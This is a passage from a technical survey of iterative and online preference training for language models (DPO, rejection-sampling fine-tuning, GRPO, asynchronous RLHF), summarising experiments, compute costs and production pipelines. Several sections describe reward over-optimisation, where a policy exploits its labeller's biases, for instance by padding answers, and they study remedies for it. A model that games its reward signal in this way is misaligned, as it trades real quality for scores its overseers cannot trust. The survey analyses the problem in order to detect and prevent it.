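Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found a case where online DPO brought no improvement. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with LoRA and an external reward model. For the offline method, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the model before training and paired the highest-scoring answer with one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. Training on these pairs raised the average score on seven Danish tests by about 0.6 points. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more.

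Both versions trained on the policy's own answers, so the result isn't evidence for using answers from other sources. When the researchers trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of answers written by aya-3B, the average gain over seven languages was 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 when they used EuroLLM-9B's own answers. They attribute the difference to on-policy data, but aya-3B has a third as many parameters, so its answers may have been worse.

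The researchers blame the failure of online DPO in the Danish comparison on feedback between the policy and the reward model, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. The Nvidia experiment with a learned reward shows that this can happen, but the Danish comparison did not measure it independently. The online run also drew only 16 answers per prompt because of limited computing power. The researchers call the result suggestive because they tested only one language and one online method.

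They also cite Pan and colleagues as having proved that online DPO reduces to SFT on the chosen answers. That theorem requires a fixed source of chosen answers, whereas here the policy writes both answers. A similar calculation is still possible. If both answers are independent samples from the current policy, the gradients of their log-probabilities sum to zero on average, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

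Lowering the rejected answer's probability therefore moves the policy, on average, in the same direction and by the same amount as raising the chosen answer's probability. While the implicit rewards are small, the average DPO update points in the same direction as imitating the chosen answers. But these answers come from the current policy and improve along with it, so they don't limit the policy the way fixed chosen answers do.

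### Starting policy, labeller and drift

The experiments differ in who wrote the fixed answers and who labelled the fresh ones.

| Experiment | Fixed answers written by | Labeller of the fresh answers | Better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Mixed sources, which the policy first imitated | Preference model trained on the fixed pairs | Fresh |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Starting policy | Automatic check or reward model | Fresh |
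| *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* | Starting policy | The final judge | Fresh, with a smaller lead in later rounds |
| The same, with a learned labeller | Starting policy | Reward model trained on the fixed pairs | Fixed |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 | Other models | Same as for the fixed answers | Fresh |
| Sun and colleagues, Zephyr in round 1 | Other models | Same as for the fixed answers | Fixed |
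| *CROCO* | Starting policy | Same as for the fixed answers | Fixed |

Zephyr's first round is the clearest case of other models' answers working better as training data than a policy's own, probably because the starting policy was weak. Fixed data from better models can include answers that a weak policy would almost never sample. Llama 3 8B Instruct had less to gain from such answers because it had already been through Meta's preference training.

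The labeller probably explains the Nvidia reversal. Online training has the labeller judge the policy's newest answers, which helps if the labels are right but does harm if the policy is exploiting a weakness in the labeller. An automatic check or direct access to the judge limits that risk.

The *CROCO* result may also reflect how little the policy changed. Training with LoRA and a low learning rate changed the test scores by less than a point, so answers sampled at the start were probably still close to those the policy would generate at the end. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on answers up to 100 updates old did not hurt performance on mathematics. In a short run with small updates, the policy drifts little from the one that produced the original answers, so fresh sampling has little to correct, but it still exposes the policy to errors in the reward model.

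These differences do not explain why the two studies disagree about answer quality. Pan and colleagues steadily improved a model by training it on higher-quality chosen answers from other sources, while Tang and colleagues gained little from pairs generated by their strongest policy, even when the rejected answers were clearly worse. The studies used different losses, and Tang and colleagues' policy was a tenth of the size of Pan and colleagues' model, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

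The experiments with Zephyr come closest to comparing freshness and quality directly. At the start, PairRM preferred Llama 3's answers to the UltraFeedback ones 62 per cent of the time and Zephyr's own only 40 per cent of the time, yet training on either set raised Zephyr's win rate by about the same amount. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, PairRM preferred Zephyr's own answers to the UltraFeedback ones 66 per cent of the time, so they were about as good as Llama 3's. Training on Zephyr's own answers then brought its win rate to 33.3 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent for training on Llama 3's.

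## What degrades over repeated rounds

Most of the experiments so far ended after two or three rounds. Longer training can make a policy worse, as DICE's third round did, and the score used in training may keep rising meanwhile. Four problems recur: the policy exploits its labeller, its answers get longer, the chosen answers in its training pairs become less probable, and its samples become too alike to learn from.

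### The policy outgrows its labeller

Over-optimisation means that the labeller's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Fresh sampling keeps the training data matched to the current policy, but a reward model that labels the new answers becomes less accurate as they diverge from the older answers it was trained on. This weakness doesn't show up on a fixed dataset if its answers resemble the reward model's training data.

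A simple calculation shows why the problem grows. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ across the policy's answers. If the loop selects an answer that scores above average, the share of its lead that reflects real quality is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

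With standard deviations of 2 for quality and 1 for error, the share is 80 per cent. After a few rounds, the policy no longer writes its worst answers, so the spread in quality might drop to 1, while unfamiliar answers might raise the spread in error to 2. The share is then 20 per cent. In this model, selection can at worst stop helping. Quality falls when the errors favour worse answers, such as padded ones.

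Some labellers remain more accurate on new answers than others. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared separately trained reward models with DPO's implicit reward, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Both were about equally accurate on test pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90 per cent of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent and a maximum of 7 per cent.

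The separate reward model and the implicit reward then each served as the labeller in iterative DPO with Gemma 2B, a small Google model. After ordinary DPO, Gemma's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1 per cent. Two further rounds raised it to 13.6 and then 13.9 per cent with the separate model, and to 11.0 and then 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward. The separate model was the better labeller, but nearly all the gain came in the first round with either one.

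Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found a much larger effect with a weak labeller. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on 30 per cent of a human preference dataset and had it label the rest. For offline training, these labels worked about as well as human ones, and usually better when each pair was weighted by the labeller's confidence. This did not hold for online training. The table shows how often an evaluation model scored the trained Qwen2.5-3B policy's answer above the SFT model's.

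| Labeller in online DPO | Anthropic dialogues | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Weak labeller | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Weak labeller, weighted by confidence | 55.1% | 46.2% |

On TL;DR, training with the weak labeller left the policy worse than the SFT model. Two tables in the paper give different figures for offline training with confidence weighting (61.3 and 56.6 per cent in one, 73.3 and 62.7 in the other), but both sets are higher than the online results.

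Both labellers had about half a billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the change in answers, and their plot of text representations shows that the policy's new answers differ from the offline pairs. But they didn't measure the labeller's accuracy on the new answers, and the ready-made model may have had better training data. The weak labeller agreed with people on only 61 to 65 per cent of pairs even within the original datasets. Confidence weighting didn't consistently help online, probably because a labeller can be confident and wrong about unfamiliar answers.

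### Retraining the labeller, or making it pessimistic

The direct remedy is to retrain the labeller on the policy's latest answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. It used PPO, but a reward model faces the same problem under a direct loss. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared the answers in place of human judges, and a much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, improvement slowed after the third.

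Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave much better results than the alternatives. A reward model trained only on recent answers is trained on few examples of older faults, so the policy can probably return to them undetected. Restarting each round from the SFT model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Runs that built on earlier policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

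Without new human comparisons, developers can instead train a pessimistic reward model, which gives low scores to answers that the existing comparisons don't support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model $r$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}})-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

Here $y_{\text{best}}$ is the answer that $r$ scores highest among 64 samples, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from the reference policy, $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the human comparisons, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The first term lowers the scores of the answers that $r$ currently rates highest. The second term counteracts this where the comparisons show that such answers are better.

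They then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR with PPO. The table gives its win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a larger model, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary model's. Not needing the penalty could be useful in iterative DPO with a reset reference, where little restrains the total drift, but the experiment used a fixed dataset and trained the policy only once. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia) describes an online method that trains the policy and the reward model against each other, while keeping the reward model within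 a set consistent with the preferences collected so far.

### Answers get longer

A small bias towards long answers can have a large effect when each round builds on the last. Suppose answer lengths under the original policy are unrelated to quality and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 150. The labeller adds 0.001 to the reward for every token. This bias is hard to notice because, when two equally good answers differ by 100 tokens, the labeller prefers the longer one only 52.5 per cent of the time.

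With a reset reference, the reward counts $t$ times over after $t$ perfectly fitted rounds, so its length term moves the mean of the normal distribution by

$$t\times\frac{0.001\times150^2}{\beta}=225\,t\ \text{tokens}\qquad\text{for }\beta=0.1$$

The average answer therefore grows from 400 tokens to 625, 850 and 1,075 over three rounds. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 625 after the first round. Growth may be faster in practice because most recipes mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen, so the longer of two equally good answers is always chosen.

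Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, observed such growth in OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their remedy, iLR-DPO, adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. Lengths are in tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. At the start of a round, the added term changes a pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and to 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is lowest when

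$$\beta\Delta=\big(r(x,y_w)-\alpha|y_w|\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

The term therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\alpha$ from the reward for each token.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K. The first round used existing answers and no length penalty.

| | Length-controlled | Raw | Characters per answer | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 72.0% |
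| Round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 | 73.7% |
| Round 2 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 | 66.4% |
| Round 3 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 65.8% |
| Round 3, no penalty at any stage | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | – |

Without the length penalty, the raw win rate ended 12 points above the length-controlled one. Such a gap is a useful warning sign. The penalty kept length steady, but mathematics performance still got worse. On Arena-Hard, a single round of offline DPO scored 22.1, while three rounds of iterative DPO scored 20.7 with the penalty and 18.1 without it.

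*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the growth in length to the similarity between a policy's own answers. The chosen and rejected answers from Mistral 7B had a similarity score of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for pairs from UltraFeedback. Reward models struggle to rank such similar answers, and Shen and colleagues suspect that DPO then pushes them apart too strongly. Replacing UltraFeedback's answers with the model's own, while keeping the same labeller, raised the average length after one round of training from 1,623 to 2,198 characters.

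Their loss adds the SFT term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and changes the margin that each pair must reach. Its pairwise part is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta-\alpha\beta m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the reference policy's log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. When $m$ is positive, the reference already agrees with the labeller and the pair must reach a larger margin; when $m$ is negative, a smaller margin is enough. Long answers usually have a lower total probability, so the change tends to strengthen updates towards shorter answers and weaken those towards longer ones.

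On Llama 3 8B Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2 per cent with answers averaging 1,977 characters. SPPO, with the same prompt source and labeller, reached 38.8 per cent with 2,066 characters. Their Arena-Hard scores were almost equal, at 33.8 and 34.0. On Mistral 7B, AIPO's raw win rate was still 8 points above its length-controlled one, so the length problem remained. Shen and colleagues also tested SimPO, a pairwise loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens. It produced much longer answers than the other losses, so averaging over tokens is not enough to control length.

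### Chosen answers become less probable

The DPO loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less probable, as in the earlier Paris example. This is more likely when the answers are similar, because lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Apart from a shared positive factor, one small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by

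$$\text{chosen: }\;\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\qquad\qquad\text{rejected: }\;g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

The margin between the chosen and rejected answers changes by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The loss on the pair therefore falls even if the chosen answer loses probability, which happens whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $\|g_l\|^2=4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$, the chosen answer changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8.

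The loss and the margin can improve even while the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, so developers need to track the two log-probabilities separately. Other answers gain that probability, and nobody checks them in offline training. Iterative training samples some of them in the next round, so a reliable labeller can correct the problem.

Falling probabilities are not always harmful. When Shen and colleagues used their adjusted margin without the SFT term, both probabilities fell but benchmark results improved. Adding the SFT term largely stopped the fall and gave better results at the same answer length. Adding the same term to plain DPO made little difference.

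### Samples become too alike

Loss of variety may be why RAFT++ slowed down. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tracked variety over nine rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning of Mistral 7B on MATH, with 32 samples per problem. It measured the proportion of distinct equations in correct solutions and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

Filtering solutions only by the final answer sharply reduced the proportion of distinct equations. The share of problems solved at least once rose at first and then declined. The model's most probable solution was correct more often than the SFT baseline's (23.0 against 17.0 per cent), but the model solved fewer problems in 32 attempts (57.2 against 60.8 per cent). Adding a reward model that scores individual steps preserved more variety and raised the share solved in 32 attempts to 62.6 per cent.

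Their method, B-STaR, adjusts the sampling temperature and the minimum score for keeping a solution before each round. It tries several settings on 600 training problems and picks the one with the highest average balance score. For one problem, this score is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of solutions kept, $n'$ is how many of them are both correct and distinct, and $n^*$ is a target number. If the target is 8, keeping two solutions, both correct, scores 0.25, as does keeping all of 64 solutions, of which 16 are correct. Keeping ten, of which eight are correct, scores 0.8.

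B-STaR set the temperature to 0.5 in the first round, when correct solutions were scarce, and had raised it to 1.1 by the fifth, when variety mattered more. It lowered the score threshold once, from 0 to −0.1. The table compares B-STaR with the same training at fixed settings.

| | Fixed settings | B-STaR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, most probable solution | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| MATH, most probable solution | 23.2% | 27.8% |
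| MATH, solved in 32 attempts | 62.6% | 67.2% |

The GSM8K result is more reliable than the MATH result, because the MATH scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 problems and a standard error of about 2 points. Adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1 per cent on GSM8K, nearly all of the gain. On the stronger Llama 3.1 8B, B-STaR beat fixed settings by 1.9 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH. Its balance score had almost stopped rising by the ninth round, so B-STaR probably delays the plateau more than it prevents it.

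### Limiting each step

Another approach is to keep each round's policy close to the previous one. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) treats iterative preference training as a proximal point method, which, like mirror descent, penalises each step for its distance from the previous point. Later work on this approach includes Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *Iterative Preference Optimization with Proximal Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) and *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026).

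Limiting the size of each policy update addresses a different problem from over-optimisation. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* distinguishes staying near the current policy, which keeps training stable, from penalising distance from the original model, which counters reward hacking. Both matter because many small, stable updates can still take the policy to answers that the labeller misjudges.

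### When to stop

The invented figures below show how these problems might appear together. The independent score is the win rate against the SFT model according to a judge not used in training.

| | Labeller's score | Independent score | Tokens per answer | Entropy per token | KL from SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 50% | 300 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1.0 | 61% | 330 | 0.80 | 6 |
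| Round 2 | 1.7 | 66% | 380 | 0.68 | 15 |
| Round 3 | 2.5 | 63% | 610 | 0.35 | 42 |

The developers should keep the model from round 2. In round 3, the labeller's score rose by more than in round 2, but the independent score fell by 3 points. A drop of that size on 800 prompts could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement to justify answers that are 60 per cent longer and far less varied.

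The independent score should matter most, because the other changes can be harmless. KL divergence normally rises during training, entropy falls when a policy puts more probability on correct answers, and some tasks need longer answers. To continue training, the developers could collect new comparisons of the round 2 model's answers, add them to the old ones and retrain the reward model. They should then resume from round 2 or the SFT model, since Wolf and colleagues found that later rounds often failed to undo early over-optimisation.

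Choosing the best round by the independent score biases that score slightly upward, so the final evaluation needs a separate test. Shen and colleagues, for example, picked the round with the highest Arena-Hard score for each AIPO model and then reported that score.

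## Computing cost and use in published training pipelines

Each extra round takes computing time, whether or not the policy improves. Suppose a team samples eight 500-token answers to each of 10,000 prompts and keeps the best and worst as a pair. The policy generates 80,000 answers, or 40 million tokens, and the labeller scores all of them. DPO then trains on 20,000 answers, or 10 million tokens, so three quarters of the generated text is not used in the DPO loss.

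We can add up this compute in token passes, where one pass runs one token through a model once. Training on a token takes about three passes, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If the reward model and the reference are the same size as the policy, and we ignore the prompts, iterative DPO needs 40 million passes for sampling, 40 million for labelling, 30 million for training and 10 million for the reference probabilities. The table compares this with other methods on the same prompts. For offline DPO, we assume that the pairs already exist.

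| | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers sampled and labelled | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Tokens sampled | 0 | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Tokens trained on | 10 million | 10 million | 5 million | 40 million |
| Token passes | 40 million | 120 million | 95 million | 200 million, or 240 million with a reference |
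| Models in the update | Policy, reference | Policy, reference | Policy | Policy, sometimes a reference |

GRPO uses the most compute per prompt because it trains on every answer. But it may improve the model more with each prompt, so the table doesn't show which method reaches a given quality with the least compute.

The choice of labeller can change these totals considerably. An automatic check of the final answer removes nearly all of the 40 million labelling passes. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers of an 8-billion-parameter policy raises the labelling passes to the equivalent of 350 million, about four fifths of the new total for iterative DPO. A self-rewarding model that grades each answer three times, writing 100 tokens each time, generates another 24 million tokens.

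Sampling also takes longer than the amount of arithmetic suggests, because a model generates a 500-token answer one token at a time but can process all 500 tokens of a finished answer at once. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), found that vLLM, a program specialised for generation, generated text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times faster than a standard training library did.

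Memory is the other constraint. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model takes 2. An 8-billion-parameter policy therefore takes about 128 GB during training, and a frozen reference model of the same size adds 16 GB. PPO also trains a value model (*Soft Policy Optimization*, 2025), which would raise the total to about 272 GB if the value model were as large as the policy.

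Iterative DPO can load its models in turn, unloading the reward model once it has scored the answers and the reference model once it has computed its probabilities for the round's pairs. Online DPO and GRPO return to sampling after every update or every few updates, so they have to keep the models in memory or reload them repeatedly.

### Sampling and training at the same time

If sampling and training alternate on separate GPUs, one group of GPUs is always idle. Asynchronous training runs both at once, so the policy trains on the last batch of answers while a slightly older copy generates the next one. If sampling a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, each step takes 60 seconds instead of 100. Overlapping the two saves at most half the time, and only when they take equally long.

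The drawback is that every update uses slightly old answers. To measure the effect, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small Pythia models on TL;DR and had the policy generate enough answers for $N$ updates at a time. The data was fully on-policy at $N=1$, while at $N=64$ the policy generated new answers four times in a run of 256 updates.

PPO gave the best results at $N=1$ and hardly changed at $N=2$, but it got much worse as the data aged. Online DPO declined least when trained on older answers, and it was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N=64$. Larger policies also declined less, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its best result even at $N=64$. A larger reward model did not reduce the decline.

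SFT on the better of two answers lost more performance than online DPO as the data aged, and the researchers suggest that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers makes DPO more robust. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, in which old data harmed a pairwise loss more than SFT. However, shuffling is a more severe test because it also gives the policy answers generated by later versions of itself, and that experiment used IPO rather than DPO as the pairwise loss.

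Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran online DPO asynchronously, with answers one update old.

| Task and model | Result, synchronous | Result, asynchronous | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 38% |
| GSM8K, Rho 1B | 52.2% accuracy | 52.6% accuracy | 41% |

The Llama comparison better isolates the speed-up from overlapping sampling and training, because both versions used vLLM on one GPU for sampling and seven GPUs for training. In the TL;DR runs, only the asynchronous version used vLLM, so part of its speed-up came from better software.

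Sampling and training rarely take equally long, so some hardware still sits idle. When sampling was slower, the researchers used the spare time to train two or three times on each batch. This raised the win rate per sample for the two smaller models but moved all the policies further from the reference. When training was slower, they drew four answers instead of two, paired the best with the worst, and halved the number of updates. The 2.8-billion-parameter model then reached nearly the same win rate as in synchronous training 2.5 times faster, but its KL divergence was again larger.

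Reasoning models gain more from asynchronous training because their answers vary widely in length. Lambert explains that one prompt can take far longer to answer than the rest of its batch, and a synchronous system has to wait for it. A fully asynchronous system fills each training batch with the most recently finished answers. It can also spread training over several data centres, since the sampling machines need new weights less often.

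The amount of staleness a training run can tolerate depends partly on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with plain GRPO, varying the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates answers. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to this interval. Above that limit, the reward eventually collapsed, and the number of updates before the collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, so a long period of rising reward doesn't prove that a run is stable.

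Measured tolerances for infrequent refreshing differ widely, partly because the number of updates is only a rough guide to how far the policy has moved. Lanchantin and colleagues lost nothing by refreshing every 100 updates in online DPO on mathematics, whereas *Soft Policy Optimization* recommends an interval of 1 to 4 for losses that assume on-policy data.

Correcting for old data can let training use older answers. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability of GRPO to importance weights, the ratios of an answer's current probability to its probability when sampled. On old data, a few answers get very large weights and dominate the update. The paper's method lowers the learning rate when this happens and uses a baseline chosen to reduce noise. It remained stable with answers 128 updates old, and on a long tool-use task it matched synchronous training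 in 40% of the time. Overlapping generation and training cannot save that much time alone, so the system probably also gained by not waiting for slow answers. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes another off-policy method that equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while using fewer samples.

### Distilling the gain into offline training

DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization) is an offline method that aims to get the benefit of iterative training from a fixed dataset, without any sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai developed it after finding that a separate preference model accounted for part of iterative DPO's advantage.

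DP3O first trains a preference model on the existing comparisons. For each pair, the model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen answer really is better. The policy then trains towards a mixture of this estimate and the original label:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,q\log p_\theta-(1-q)\log(1-p_\theta),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $p_\theta=\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))$ is the policy's own estimate, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO. The loss has the same form as CREAM's, with $q$ in place of the consistency rate, but $q$ differs from pair to pair, so DP3O can treat pairs with a narrow preference differently from pairs with a clear one.

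The table shows results for Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues. The win rate averages two comparisons, one against the starting model's answers and one against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by a separate reward model. In the noisy condition, 30 per cent of the labels were flipped.

| Method | Win rate | Win rate, noisy labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 0.92 hours |
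| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative training, although Zhang and colleagues call it comparable to iterative DPO. With noisy labels it did better than iterative DPO, which uses an unreliable model's estimates to label responses as definite winners and losers. When 45 per cent of the labels were flipped, iterative DPO got worse in each round and ended at 11.3 per cent, compared with 39.9 per cent for DP3O.

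Another version combined sampling with distillation, using the preference model's probabilities as soft labels for newly sampled answers. It reached 74.3 per cent with clean labels, 6.3 points above DP3O. Both methods used the same kind of soft labels, so the difference must come from the new answers and the repeated rounds.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta documented one of the largest uses of these methods in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3's post-training ran for six rounds, each combining rejection-sampling fine-tuning with DPO.

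1. Annotators compared answers from two different models and sometimes edited the better one.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The latest chat model, or the best one for a particular skill, wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.
4. SFT trained the pretrained model on these answers, together with other synthetic data and a little human-written data.
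5. DPO trained the result, mainly on the newest comparisons.

The reward model learned from old and new comparisons, while DPO used pairs close to what the current policy would write. These pairs came from several models of the previous rounds, so they were not strictly on-policy. The developers also tried PPO, which Llama 2 had used in its last stage, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

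"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports two changes to the DPO loss. Excluding the tokens that mark the format of a conversation from the loss stopped the model from repeating itself or ending answers abruptly. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2, kept their probability from falling. During sampling, PagedAttention, a memory-management technique that lets all the answers to a prompt share the stored computation for that prompt, more than doubled the number of tokens generated per second.

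The labeller mattered for Llama 3's programming data. In early experiments, the smaller models improved when trained on a larger model's code, but the 405-billion-parameter model gained nothing from training on its own code and sometimes got worse. The developers then ran its solutions through syntax checks and tests and asked it to fix any failures. It corrected about 20 per cent of the solutions this way. Only solutions that passed went into the resulting dataset of about a million dialogues.

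The Llama 3 developers used earlier versions of the model to grade code and kept only code with perfect scores. Benchmark results fell because this filter removed too many difficult prompts. The developers solved this by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until those answers passed.

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used much less of its own output. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, of which 19,444 (7 per cent) were labelled on-policy. In each of these, one answer came from the SFT model being trained and the other from another model. GPT-4o rated the answers, and DPO then trained the model on the finished dataset, with each log-ratio divided by the answer's length.

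The developers got better average results by adding on-policy pairs than by using only other models' answers, without running an online loop. Expanding a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts brought no average improvement, but adding new prompts did. For a team with a fixed budget, this suggests sampling answers to more prompts before extracting more pairs from each one.

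The same institute's open pipeline for Olmo 3, a 2025 model, used preference pairs built from other models' answers. Preference training therefore doesn't always need the policy's own answers, though on-policy pairs might have done as well or better.

### Between stages of reinforcement learning

Much of the training that teaches models to reason now uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rejection sampling is still used alongside it to turn what a policy learned through reinforcement learning into an SFT dataset. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of stage. After reinforcement learning has converged, the policy generates many answers, filters remove the poor ones, and the rest are combined with existing SFT data, often for a total of around 800,000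 examples.

Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026) describes a recent use of rejection sampling. The model interprets images and plans actions for robots, and it has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. After SFT, a first stage of GRPO rewarded correct answers to tasks such as estimating distances or locating objects. The resulting policy then generated four solutions to each question in a large pool. The developers kept solutions that passed an automatic check and whose reasoning a language model rated as sound, and they favoured questions on which the four solutions agreed.

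The developers mixed the roughly one million remaining solutions with direct answers and used them to fine-tune the original pretrained model rather than the GRPO policy, whose answers had become too narrow. They ran this cycle once, then used GRPO again to train one specialist for tasks with graded scores and another for tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and merged the two.

The developers included the middle stage partly because they saw reinforcement learning as an expensive way to produce reasoning on a large scale. Their GRPO runs sampled 16 answers per question, four times as many as the rejection-sampling stage. The finished model ranked first among models of similar size on 19 of 38 benchmarks, but that comparison doesn't show how much the rejection-sampling stage contributed.

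This pipeline doesn't use preference pairs, but one robotics model is not enough to tell whether developers in general have stopped using them. Zhao and colleagues find that recent systems increasingly combine SFT, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning and transfer from teacher models. They describe such transfer as a way to preserve useful behaviour from one training stage to the next, and rejection sampling serves the same purpose in Tencent's pipeline.
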